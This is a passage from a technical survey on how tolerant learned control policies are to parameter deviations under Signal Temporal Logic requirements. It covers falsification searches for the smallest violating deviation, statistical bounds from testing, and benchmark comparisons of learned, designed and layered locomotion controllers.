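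*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) recommends this kind of normalisation because a value that mixes units has no direct physical meaning. But careless normalisation can be misleading. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a requirement limits both a vehicle's speed and its engine revolutions. Dividing by a common range wide enough for thousands of revolutions reduces a comfortable value of 45 to 0.02, so a safe drive looks close to a violation.

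Taking the minimum also discards most of the signal. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a robot that must be past position 5 with more than 30% battery. At position 6 the value is 1, whether the battery is at 31% or full. Likewise, a car that is 0.1 metres over the line for one step gets the same value, −0.1, as one that stays there for the whole drive. Some variants of the logic average over time instead, but an average can cancel a brief violation.

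A larger problem is that an engineer can't tell from this number how much the car itself can change. A value of 0.1 means that any drive within 0.1 of this one, in both quantities, also meets the requirement, but the extra weight needed to shift the drive by 0.1 remains unknown. In the lane-keeping example of the previous section, a car that starts in the middle with no wind stays there whatever its steering gain. Every gain therefore has the full value of 1, even though the gains perform very differently in wind.

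### Tolerance as a set of deviations

Zhang and colleagues define tolerance over the parameters of the system. They start from a *parametric system*, a family of Markov decision processes with one member M^δ for each parameter value δ. All members have the same states, actions and reward, but the transition function T^δ and the distribution of starting states I^δ depend on δ.

M^δ‖π denotes the member with parameter δ controlled by policy π. The policy *tolerates* δ, with respect to an STL requirement φ, if M^δ‖π satisfies φ, regardless of reward. The policy's *tolerance* is the largest set of parameter values it tolerates.

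STL judges one trajectory at a time, while a system with any randomness can produce many. Zhang and colleagues choose *strict satisfaction*, under which every trajectory that the system can produce must have a robustness value of at least zero:

Δ = { δ : ρ(φ, σ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory σ of M^δ‖π }

A car exactly on the line passes, even though |y| < 1 is false there. The tolerance depends only on the sign of ρ, so the choice of units for y and v cannot change it. That choice can still misdirect a search that uses the size of ρ to find violations.

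For the lane-keeping car, this set contains pairs of values for the steering strength b and the constant sideways push d. A car that starts in the middle with no steering delay stays within 1 metre of it if 0 < b·k ≤ 2 and |d| ≤ min(b·k, 1).

| Gain k | ρ at nominal parameters | Largest constant push tolerated at b = 1 | Largest b tolerated with a slight push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
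| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.33 |

A policy with a gain of 1 withstands more wind than one with a gain of 0.5, but the policy with a gain of 0.5 still works when the steering is three times too strong. Each tolerates deviations that the other does not, so neither is more tolerant in general.

One measure of tolerance is the distance from the nominal parameters δ₀ to the nearest deviation that breaks the requirement. For a neural network controlling a complex plant, computing this distance is more practical than mapping the whole set of tolerated deviations, which Zhang and colleagues consider intractable. They note that the set may be non-convex or disconnected. A single distance doesn't describe that shape, because it measures how much deviation the policy withstands only in its weakest direction.

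### Strict and probabilistic satisfaction

Strict satisfaction is very demanding when the system is random. Suppose the sideways push on the car at each step is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. With k = 1, each correction cancels the previous push, so the car leaves its lane only if a single push exceeds ten standard deviations. This happens less than once in 10²² steps, but because it is possible, the car fails strict satisfaction even at its nominal parameters. It would fail with any other gain too, so the tolerance is empty for good and bad policies alike. Strict satisfaction is therefore useful mainly when disturbances have hard limits.

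Random testing also cannot confirm strict satisfaction. If 100 independent runs show no violation, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation probability is below about 3%. A single run with a violation disproves strict satisfaction, so a search for counterexamples suits this definition.

Under a probabilistic definition, the policy would tolerate δ at level p if a run of M^δ‖π satisfies φ with probability at least p. Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work. The tolerated set would grow as p falls, and an engineer could choose p based on how much harm a violation does. The engineer would also have to specify the length of a run, since a 99.9% chance of satisfying φ in a one-minute drive becomes only about 94% over an hour if the minutes are independent.

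δ may itself be random, which introduces a second probability. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drone that carries a payload across a valley. Requiring success in all weather is pessimistic, since there may be no strategy that works in a rare storm. The paper instead bounds the probability that the weather on a randomly drawn day allows the drone to meet its specification. The method samples weather conditions from historical data, checks the specification exactly for each sample, and converts the number of samples that pass into a bound, such as "at least 80% of days, with confidence of at least 90%". The number of samples needed does not grow with the number of parameters, and several thousand gave tight bounds in the paper's tests.

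However, their figure would make a fixed policy look more tolerant than it is, because it assumes the drone can use a different strategy for each day's weather, whereas a deployed network uses the same weights every day. The sampling would work equally well with a fixed policy. The result would still be a share of all days, so if the failures all fall on windy days, an operator who flies in the windy season will see a much higher failure rate.

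### What the definition leaves to the engineer

Tolerance covers only the parameters chosen for variation. Zhang and colleagues' six benchmark systems vary parameters including masses, wind, gravity, steering strength and water flow, but none varies a delay or a sensor error, although the definition allows for both. This omission can affect which controller looks safer. For the lane-keeping car with b and d as parameters, the nearest violation is at a distance of 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.45 for k = 0.5, so k = 1 looks safer, although it performs worse with a steering delay.

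The distance depends on how the engineer scales the parameters. Zhang and colleagues list two deviations of CarRun, whose nominal multipliers are 20 for turning and 0.5 for speed. The first deviation changes them to (16.566, 0.409) and the second to (15.136, 0.447). On their normalised scale, the second deviation is smaller, with a distance of 0.184 compared with 0.190 for the first. If each change is instead measured as a fraction of the nominal value, the first is smaller, with a distance of 0.25 compared with 0.27.

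The choice of norm, the rule for combining several changes into one distance, has a similar effect. For the lane-keeping car with k = 0.5, straight-line distance puts the nearest point on the tolerance boundary at b = 0.8 and d = 0.4, a combination of weakened steering and wind. Adding up the absolute changes puts it at d = 0.5 with the steering intact, so the two norms would lead an engineer to fix different things.

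Zhang and colleagues look for small deviations first, arguing that these are more likely to occur. This is reasonable for manufacturing errors, which scatter around the intended value, but not for loads and weather. A delivery van that leaves the depot full every morning is far from its empty mass every working day, while a slight error in its wheelbase may never occur. Where records of loads or wind exist, it seems better to prioritize deviations by probability than by size.

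Treating a disturbance as a constant parameter is also risky. With k = 1.5, the lane-keeping car tolerates any constant push up to 1 metre per step. But a push of only 0.6 that reverses direction at every step moves the car to 0.6, −0.9 and then 1.05 metres, out of its lane on the third step. The car already overshoots the lane centre at each step, and the reversed push carries it further. The definition can cover such cases if δ is a limit within which the disturbance can vary. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, the parameters are the lowest and highest acceleration of the car in front.

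There is evidence that trained policies compare differently when parameters drift during a test than when they stay constant. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, retested the legged robots against a learned opponent that could shift the parameters by about a thousandth of their range at each step. Domain randomization scored 1.47 against 1.00 for M2TD3, whereas its worst-case score with constant parameters had been 0.52 against 1.00. The learned opponent may have missed the most harmful drift, so 1.47 could be too high.

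### Safe envelopes and resilience

Two of the researchers who defined tolerance had earlier helped develop a version for systems with finitely many states. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) model the environment as a diagram of states with labelled transitions between them. A deviation is a set of extra transitions, which represent behavior not expected of the environment. The *safe envelope* is the collection of all maximal sets of extra transitions under which the system remains safe.

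The main case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw killed several patients. A nurse chooses X-ray or electron mode, presses enter, waits for a ready message and fires the beam. The machine must never fire an X-ray unless a part called the flattener is in place. The model meets this requirement when the nurse presses the keys in the intended order, so ordinary verification finds nothing wrong. The envelope shows which unintended key presses the machine also tolerates. It is strictly smaller than the envelope of the Therac-20, an otherwise similar machine. Comparing the two exposed the software bug, and correcting it made the envelopes equal.

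Envelopes avoid the problem with distance, because one deviation exceeds another only if it contains all the other's transitions. A separate constraint excludes physically impossible deviations. However, many deviations cannot be ranked against each other, and the method needs a complete finite model. The number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid listing them all, but a car whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many.

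Control theory has a more closely related measure, *resilience*. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) considers a system x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + d(t), in which each component of the disturbance d can take any value between −ε and ε at every step. The resilience from a given starting state is the largest ε for which all resulting trajectories satisfy the requirement. Because d can change at every step, this definition covers the reversing wind. With k = 1.5, the lane-keeping car has a resilience of 0.5, which is half the constant push it tolerates. With k = 1, its resilience is 1.

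Saoud and colleagues stress that resilience differs from the robustness value, which is based on widening the finished trajectory by a fixed amount and ignores how the system reacts. In one of their examples, a system lands exactly on the shared edge of two adjoining target boxes. Its resilience is zero for either box alone, because the slightest push can make it miss that box. For "one box or the other", its resilience is 0.5, because a push out of one box leads into the other. The STL rule for "or" takes the larger of the two single-box values, which gives zero here.

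Computing resilience requires a known f, which here includes the controller. It can be computed exactly for linear systems and simple requirements, and *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds for STL requirements in continuous time. Other methods estimate the value from samples. In a cruise-control example in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a few simulated trajectories missed their target although the disturbance stayed below the computed resilience of 0.036. Zhang and colleagues treat the plant and the policy as black boxes that they can only run. Their definition therefore applies to a neural network in any simulator, but simulation runs can only show that a deviation breaks the requirement, not that the policy tolerates it.

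## How do engineers find the smallest deviation that causes a violation?

Zhang and colleagues use simulation to search for failures, particularly those close to the nominal parameters, which they call *tolerance falsification*. The engineer specifies a range of parameter values that the policy is supposed to tolerate, and a program looks for a value in that range that breaks the requirement.

For a deviation δ, let Γ(δ) be the lowest STL robustness value of any trajectory that the plant can produce under the policy. The search for the smallest deviation with a violating trajectory is then

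minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖  subject to  Γ(δ) < 0

The double bars stand for straight-line distance on the normalised scale from the previous section.

Finding any violation, however large the deviation, is an ordinary falsification problem, and engineers have had tools for that since about 2010. Breach works with models in Matlab's Simulink, and PSY-TaLiRo works with simulators written in Python. Both repeatedly run a simulation, compute the STL robustness value, and change the inputs to lower it. They can also vary the plant's parameters, but they have no built-in way to search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation.

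### Why distance and violation conflict

Small deviations tend to leave the requirement satisfied, so a search that lowers the distance usually raises the STL value. Minimising the sum of the two numbers can fail to resolve this conflict, even on the lane-keeping car from the earlier sections.

Take a gain of 0.5, normal steering strength and a constant sideways push d. The car settles 2d metres from the middle, so its lowest STL value is 1 − 2d, and the smallest violating push is just above 0.5. Now give distance a weight w and add it to the STL value:

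(1 − 2d) + w·d = 1 + (w − 2)·d

No weight w makes the smallest violating push the unique minimizer of the sum. If w is below 2, the sum falls as the push d grows, so the search moves toward the strongest push in the range. If w is above 2, the sum is lowest at d = 0, where there is no violation. If w is 2, the sum is the same for every push.

Some weights would work on a plant with curved trade-offs, but the engineer can't choose one in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried the plain sum, which they call one-layer search, by changing the objective in Breach and PSY-TaLiRo. They found that it passes over small deviations that barely violate the requirement. For example, a deviation at distance 0.15 with an STL value of −0.01 scores 0.14, which ranks below one at distance 0.40 with a value of −0.50, because the latter has a lower score of −0.10. The search still records every violating deviation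 it encounters, so it may find a fairly small one on the way to a large one.

### The two-layer search

The alternative is to split the search in two. An upper layer chooses deviations, and a lower layer looks for the worst trajectory under each of them. One round goes like this:

1. The upper layer proposes a batch of deviations. For CarRun, each deviation is a pair of numbers: a turn multiplier and a speed multiplier.
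2. For each pair, the program sets up a simulator with those values.
3. The lower layer runs the policy in that simulator many times. It changes the starting state or the inputs between runs to make the STL value as low as possible, and the lowest value it finds serves as the estimate of Γ(δ).
4. The program scores the deviation, taking into account whether it caused a violation and how far it is from nominal.
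5. The upper layer uses the scores to propose the next batch.

Both layers use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) as their optimiser. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution with a centre, an overall width and a shape. After scoring a batch, it moves the centre towards the best candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions where they lay. The width grows while successive moves go the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. If the best scores in CarRun come from pairs in which both multipliers are too low, after a few batches the distribution is a long ellipse along the diagonal towards low values of both, and most new candidates are such pairs.

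CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates, not a formula for the plant or the slope of the score, so it suits a neural network and a simulator that engineers can run but not analyse. It can still settle on a candidate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Zhang and colleagues connected other optimisers to the upper layer, including random sampling and an ant-colony method, and chose CMA-ES because it did best among the evolutionary methods in preliminary tests.

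This kind of search takes far fewer simulations than checking every combination of parameter values. To map the parameter space, the researchers divided it into a 20 × 20 grid and ran a falsifier in each of the 400 cells. At 100 simulations per cell, that is 40,000 simulations for two parameters. They varied four parameters in one of their systems, and an equally fine grid over all four would have 160,000 cells.

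The lower layer can miss the worst trajectory. The true Γ(δ) is then lower than the estimate, so a deviation that appears tolerable may cause a violation.

### The trajectory-similarity heuristic

Near the edge of the tolerated set, many deviations have almost the same STL value, so the upper layer has little to guide it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider how similar the worst trajectory under a deviation is to the worst trajectory under nominal parameters. They reason that a trained policy is overfitted to its simulator, so its behaviour drifts as the parameters move away from their nominal values. A trajectory unlike the nominal one may therefore mean that a violation is near, even if the STL value hasn't fallen much.

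To compare two trajectories, write each as a long list of numbers, Tr_δ and Tr_δ₀, and compute their cosine similarity:

(Tr_δ · Tr_δ₀) / (‖Tr_δ‖ · ‖Tr_δ₀‖)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other, and it falls as their patterns diverge. The program adds it to the STL value, and lower totals are better. For the two CarRun deviations from the previous section, the numbers are as follows:

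| Turn and speed multipliers | Distance | Lowest STL value | Similarity | STL value plus similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.566 and 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 | 1.030 |
| 15.136 and 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 | 1.120 |

Neither deviation causes a violation. By STL value alone, the deviation to (15.136, 0.447) looks slightly more promising. Including similarity reverses the order and makes the gap much wider, so the search moves towards (16.566, 0.409). According to the paper, this direction might be more likely to lead to a violation, but the example doesn't show that it does.

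Cosine similarity also ignores size. If the trajectories recorded only the car's sideways position in metres, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, 1.2, 0.9 would have a similarity of exactly 1, although the second car leaves a lane with limits at 1 metre. So the heuristic detects changes in the pattern of movement better than increases in its size.

### Results on six systems

Zhang and colleagues ran each search three times on each of six simulated systems. A run of the one-layer search used 10,000 simulations, and a run of the two-layer search used the same number, with 100 simulations for each of 100 deviations. The table gives the distance of the nearest violation each method found in its three runs.

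| System | Parameters varied | One-layer | Two-layer | Two-layer with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart mass, pole mass, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | Wind, turbulence, gravity | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | Driving force, speed and steering multipliers | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | Speed and turn multipliers | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
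| Cruise control | Car mass, lowest and highest acceleration of the car ahead | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | Inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found a nearer violation than the one-layer search wherever both could run. The difference was largest in LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land upright near a target. The one-layer search found no violation there in 30,000 simulations, although one exists very close to the nominal parameters. The falsification tool could not represent the cruise-control parameters, so that system has no one-layer result.

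The nearest violation found with the heuristic was closer in four of the six systems, by a third in CarCircle but only 3% in CarRun. In cruise control it was a quarter further away than without the heuristic, and in the water tank it was further away than even the one-layer result. Yet the heuristic found 110 violations in cruise control, compared with 43 without it, so a search can find many more violations while missing the nearest. This may be because the heuristic favours unusual trajectories, which larger deviations tend to produce. The average distance of the violations also rose in four of the six systems, which the paper attributes to the heuristic exploring more of the violating region.

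These distances are hard to interpret on their own, but the two CarRun deviations in the earlier table imply that one unit of distance corresponds to about 30 on the turn multiplier or 0.6 on the speed multiplier. A distance of 0.156 is therefore equivalent to changing either multiplier alone by about a fifth of its nominal value. An error of that size in how strongly a car responds to its commands seems plausible. The direction of the deviation also matters. The search found no violation at either of the two deviations in that table, even though they are further away, at 0.190 and 0.184.

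### What three runs can support

For a given controller, a single violation is enough to set an upper bound on the smallest deviation that causes one. Once a search has found a CarCircle trajectory that crosses a wall at distance 0.068 from nominal, the nearest violation for that policy is at most 0.068 away, even if the search found it by luck. An engineer can sometimes tighten this bound with little computation by moving the deviation halfway back towards nominal and running the lower layer again.

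Three runs are much weaker evidence of which search method is better. The table shows only the best of three random runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. If two methods were equally good, each would find the smaller distance about half the time. The heuristic did so on four of six systems, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good 34% of the time. The two-layer search beat the one-layer search in all five comparisons, counting LunarLander, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

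But the layers may not fully explain that score. Breach ran the one-layer search with CMA-ES, whereas PSY-TaLiRo, which handled the Python systems, ran it with a different optimiser, dual annealing. The water tank is the only system on which both kinds of search used CMA-ES, and there the distances were almost equal, 0.299 and 0.296. Separating the effect of the layers from that of the optimiser would require running both searches with CMA-ES on all the systems, more than three times each.

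### Newer falsification tools

Most recent work on falsification keeps the plant's parameters fixed and searches for inputs that break the requirement. The lower layer of a tolerance search does the same job, so progress here could reduce the computation a tolerance search needs or make it more reliable. Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. In the 2025 edition, each tool had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers count how many runs succeed and how many simulations the successful runs needed. They don't compare computing time, because the teams use different machines.

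Many of the tools run fewer simulations by learning a *surrogate*, a fast approximate model of the plant, and searching that instead. FReaK, which had the best 2025 result on 20 of 21 requirements in one comparison, fits a linear model and computes which trajectories the model can produce. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses decision trees as surrogates and found violations in 33 of 37 test problems. The number of simulations needed to build and search the tree was found by trial and error, so an engineer with a new plant would have to repeat that tuning.

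*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) presents a method suited to plants on which each experiment is expensive. A program trains a neural network to predict how the plant's state changes over time, then searches for a compact formula that approximates the network. It uses the formula to compute the input that should violate the requirement most strongly, and tests that input on the actual system. If the requirement holds, the program adds the new data to the training set and repeats the process.

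Kötz and colleagues tested their program on a simulated magnet that a neural-network controller holds in the air above a coil. On two requirements about how quickly the magnet settles after its target position changes, the program always found a violation within four rounds. On a harder requirement, it succeeded in six of ten runs, with an average of 4.8 experiments. It discarded real violations if the optimiser had not properly converged when it produced them. An engineer would keep these, so six out of ten underestimates the success rate in practical use. However, they tested only this one system, and they chose one without abrupt switches between modes.

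*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) replaces the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the STL requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts, including the moment at which each came closest to a violation. The model returns the next input to try. One requirement is that a car with an automatic transmission must stay at or below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Each input specifies the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. Full throttle without braking takes the car to 120.2 at the 20-second mark, and the model proposed this on its first attempt in all ten runs. FReaK needed 4.8 simulations on average to find a violation.

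The language model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements, and on six of them it always succeeded at the first attempt. The input names clearly help. When a smaller model received only numbered inputs and scores, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations for the speed requirement and failed in one of ten runs. With the names and the requirement, it needed an average of 1.4. But names don't explain every first-attempt success. On one requirement for a neural-network controller, the smaller model succeeded at the first attempt in every run even without them. A simple rule that tries the limits of each input first would also have found the full-throttle case.

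The language model found no violations for four of the requirements. Two of these concern the car's gear, which changes in whole steps, so the STL value stays flat over wide ranges of inputs and doesn't show which way to change them. On another requirement, the model succeeded in one run of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited their tool to 100 simulations per run to save money, which may partly explain these results.

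Neither of these 2026 tools searches for the smallest deviation, and both would be hard to fit into the lower layer. When the policy tolerates a deviation, there is no violation to find, so the lower layer makes every attempt it is allowed. The stronger language model took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission example. At that speed, 100 deviations with 100 attempts each would take more than nine days. A surrogate has to represent the plant under each new deviation, so engineers must either retrain it each time or include the parameters in the model. Either tool is most worthwhile when a simulation takes minutes or hours.

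### Using a violation

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the violations they find to retrain the controller or to build a run-time monitor that detects when the system is drifting into an unsafe region. A recorded violation is more useful for either purpose than a low average score because it includes the parameter values and the trajectory. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) builds the search into training, so that a ship's policy learns from traffic situations in which it broke the rules.

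Before retraining a controller, engineers should check whether the deviation can occur in practice and whether any controller could cope with it. If the car ahead brakes harder than the following car physically can, a collision may be unavoidable. Retraining may also remove the old violation but introduce another at a smaller deviation, so engineers have to run the whole search again.

### When a search finds nothing

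If the tests are independent random runs, the absence of violations gives a definite statistical bound. Suppose that a run violates the requirement with probability p. Then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After 300 runs without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability per run is below about 0.99%. For N runs without a violation, this 95% bound is approximately 3/N.

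*CORE-RL* gives the corresponding figures for tests with some failures. To show with 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 5%, a tester needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail. The paper also suggests deciding how many runs to do as the results come in, which saves effort but weakens the guarantee unless the tester corrects for it. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a probability of just under 10% of passing the 45-run test, as intended. If the tester extends the test to 77 runs whenever exactly one of the first 45 fails, that probability rises to about 14.5%.

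The bound also covers only the conditions that the tester sampled, so it can be misleading. In the transmission example from the 2025 competition, ten runs of random sampling, with up to 1,500 simulations each, never made the car exceed 120. Fifteen thousand simulations without a violation put the violation probability below about 0.02%. That bound is correct for a driver who moves the pedals at random, but a driver who floors the accelerator exceeds the limit every time.

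Test results also apply only to the parameters tested, so 300 clean runs at a car's nominal mass don't bound the violation rate when the car is loaded. A tester can examine many deviations separately, but each one adds another chance that an unsafe controller passes by luck. *CORE-RL* corrects for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the deviations. With 100 deviations and 300 clean runs at each, the upper bound on the violation probability that holds for all of them together at 95% confidence is about 2.5% per run, compared with 1% for a single deviation tested alone.

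These formulas don't apply to runs that an optimiser has chosen. CMA-ES picks each batch from the results of previous ones, so the runs are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. If a two-layer search runs 10,000 simulations and finds no violation, the engineer can't conclude that the violation probability is below 3 in 10,000. The result may still be more reassuring than 10,000 random runs, since the search targeted weak points, but it has no confidence level. As a practical compromise, the engineer can use the search to find the most worrying deviation and then do 300 fresh, independent runs there, for which the 1% bound is valid at that deviation.

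For some policies, engineers can calculate how much deviation is permitted instead of searching for a single counterexample. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) presents a method for calculating how large sensor errors can become before a policy's expected reward drops by more than a chosen amount. In one version of the problem, the worst-case error stays fixed over time, as with a badly calibrated sensor. But the method requires a complete model of the plant and its sensors, and it limits the loss of reward, not violations of an STL requirement.

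## How do learned controllers fare in tests, alone and against conventional ones?

Most published robustness tests are simpler than a falsification search, which looks for a deviation that breaks a particular controller. Researchers choose a few disturbances and parameter changes in advance, run several controllers under each, and compare the scores. Policies trained only under nominal conditions tend to do badly in these tests, as do many conventional controllers. It is hard to say which kind is more robust because most comparisons change several things at once.

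### Learned policies on their own

The broadest set of tests is Robust-Gymnasium, the source of the disruptors described in the first section. Gu and colleagues built it from more than sixty tasks in eleven families of simulated machines, including walking robots, robot hands and teams of robots. The user picks a task and adds disruptors to the observation, the action or the environment, though not every task supports every kind of disruptor.

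Their own experiments cover a small part of this. In the simplest, the researchers used PPO to train HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its sensor readings or its commands. The commands range from −1 to 1, so this noise is moderate. The reward fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the policy had been trained without noise. Policies trained with SAC, another standard learning algorithm, also lost reward.

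Methods designed to cope with change can also perform worse when conditions vary. One of them, OMPO, was used to train a four-legged robot while gravity varied between its normal value and twice that value from one episode to the next, and the wind varied by 20% either way. OMPO earned much less reward than it did under fixed conditions. The same happened with a hopping robot whose torso length varied between 0.3 and 0.5. Not all of the lost reward reflects poor control, because a robot that weighs twice as much can't run as fast on the same motors, whatever its policy. Separating the two effects would require comparing OMPO with a policy trained specifically for each gravity.

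Methods built for robustness also differ in what they are designed to handle. In a door-opening task, Gu and colleagues changed the door's distance and the height of its handle together. RSC, which is designed for misleading correlations like this one, kept a steady reward, while two other robust methods did worse.

An older and smaller test found no consistent benefit from robust training. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared PPO and SAC with two methods that train against simulated opponents. The task was to balance a pole on a sliding cart. With random noise, the four methods scored about the same. When an extra force on the cart switched on and stayed on, PPO did best, losing no reward until the force exceeded 5 newtons. The methods withstood larger forces if the force lasted only two steps. Every test run began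 from the same position, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

### Learned and designed controllers on the same robots

*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies and conventional controllers in the same way. Language models wrote the conventional controllers. Each model had one hour to write a controller as a single readable program without neural networks, and for the walking robots the models mostly used textbook methods.

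A run succeeds if the robot stays upright and covers a set distance, such as 3 metres. To pass, a controller must succeed in at least 90% of 40 runs on the nominal robot, and again under each change to the robot or its surroundings. This test is close to the probabilistic version of tolerance, checked at a few chosen deviations.

The learned policies trained only on nominal parameters often failed under changed conditions. The one-legged hopper stayed up in all runs under one of the four changes, in 62% of runs under another, and in none under the other two. The two-legged walker fell when its motors were 20% weaker, and the humanoid stayed up in only 62.5% of runs with that change.

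Designed controllers did no better when the task specified only speed and reward. Wei and colleagues retested 17 of these controllers, each of which had earned at least 90% of the learned policy's return on the nominal robot. With motors 20% weaker, all but one failed in each of 16 test runs. The exception, a hopper controller, succeeded in 69% of its runs. Weaker motors scale down every command, and the lower gain margin measures tolerance to this kind of change.

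The table shows four of the designed controllers. For comparison, the learned policies had returns of 4,701 on the walker and 5,579 on the humanoid.

| Designed controller | Return | Torso 20% heavier | Friction 30% lower | Motors 20% weaker | Gravity 10% stronger | 75-newton push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, for speed | 5,265 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Walker, slower | 3,254 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
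| Humanoid, for speed | 6,315 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humanoid, for speed and robustness | 6,027 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The slower walker uses SIMBICON, a 2007 method that steps through a fixed cycle of poses and places each foot according to how the body is leaning and moving. It earns 69% of the learned policy's return and survives every test in the suite. Both humanoids in the table also use SIMBICON, so the method doesn't explain why only one of them falls. The other stays up because its task demanded robustness. Only two of nine attempts at that task succeeded, but they show that a controller can be both fast and robust.

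Wei and colleagues also trained SAC policies with domain randomization. These policies passed the robustness tests at walking pace on the walker and the humanoid, but passed none on the hopper. On the humanoid, the version trained with varied physics and pushes also failed the combined test of speed and robustness. Under large pushes, the ranking of learned and designed controllers reversed. At 100 newtons, a policy trained with pushes, noise and delay succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the best designed controller.

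Two of these results are weaker than they look. For the test of speed and robustness, Wei and colleagues kept only changes that the plain SAC policy survived in 90% of runs. That policy therefore passes the test by construction, and the failure came from one randomized policy. In another test, with noise and delay, a randomized policy failed under a single change, where it succeeded in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%) and needed 36 to pass.

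The paper reports several limits. Each learned policy is one checkpoint from one training run, so a failure may be due to an unlucky run. Similarly, an experienced engineer with more than an hour might design a better controller than those tested. Each language model made only three attempts per task, too few to estimate success rates. All tests were in simulation.

### A learned layer above a conventional controller

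A third option is to keep part of the conventional controller and use a learned policy to direct it. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) tested this in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* on a simulated Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot, walking on flat ground.

One of the three controllers is fully conventional. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short sequence of commands on a model of the plant, applies the first command and then plans again from the next measurement. Here MPC plans the forces between the feet and the ground, and a *whole-body controller* turns those forces into joint commands 500 times a second. In the second controller, called joint-space learning in the paper, a policy sets target angles for the twelve joints directly. The third keeps the whole-body controller but replaces MPC with a policy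 that, 100 times a second, adjusts the desired forces, the footholds, the body's speed and height, and the rhythm of the gait.

The disturbance is a sudden change in the body's velocity in one of six directions, at one of ten sizes from 0.5 to 5 metres per second. Each policy gets 100 runs in each of the 60 resulting conditions. For a 15-kilogram robot, a change of 1 metre per second is equivalent to a 75-newton push lasting a fifth of a second. The robot survives if it doesn't fall or tip too far in the 5.5 seconds after the disturbance.

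| Controller | Mean survival over the 60 conditions | Spread over three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with whole-body control | 50.35% | one fixed controller |
| Joint-space learning | 54.01% | ± 5.55 |
| Learned layer above whole-body control | 77.29% | ± 1.15 |

Joint-space learning's lead over MPC is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the two perform about equally. The layered controller's advantage over MPC is much larger. It survived every run with pushes of up to 2 metres per second in every direction. The leftward push at which half the runs fail rose from 2.26 metres per second with MPC to 4.19 with the layered controller.

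To see where the advantage came from, Banuş and colleagues trained new policies, each with one kind of adjustment disabled. Disabling foothold adjustments lowered survival by 10.8 percentage points, and no other change lowered it by more than 2.4. Even without foothold adjustments, survival was 66.6%, well above MPC's. But disabling them also made the robot slightly better at withstanding downward disturbances.

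The training conditions may explain much of the result. The layered policy was trained on velocity jumps in the same six directions, up to 3 metres per second. The joint-space policy was trained with an existing recipe that wasn't tuned for this test, and Banuş and colleagues warn that its score is not an upper limit for joint-space learning. They kept mass and friction fixed during the test, so the result applies only to disturbances, not to parameter deviations.

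There is an independent reason to expect layered designs to train well. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar design in which a policy adds a correction to the commands of a conventional controller. The conventional controller already works reasonably well in the first training episode, so the policy only has to learn to correct for the nominal model's errors. This could also explain why the layered walking policies varied so little between training runs, although three runs are too few to be sure.

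### Learning and MPC when the model is wrong

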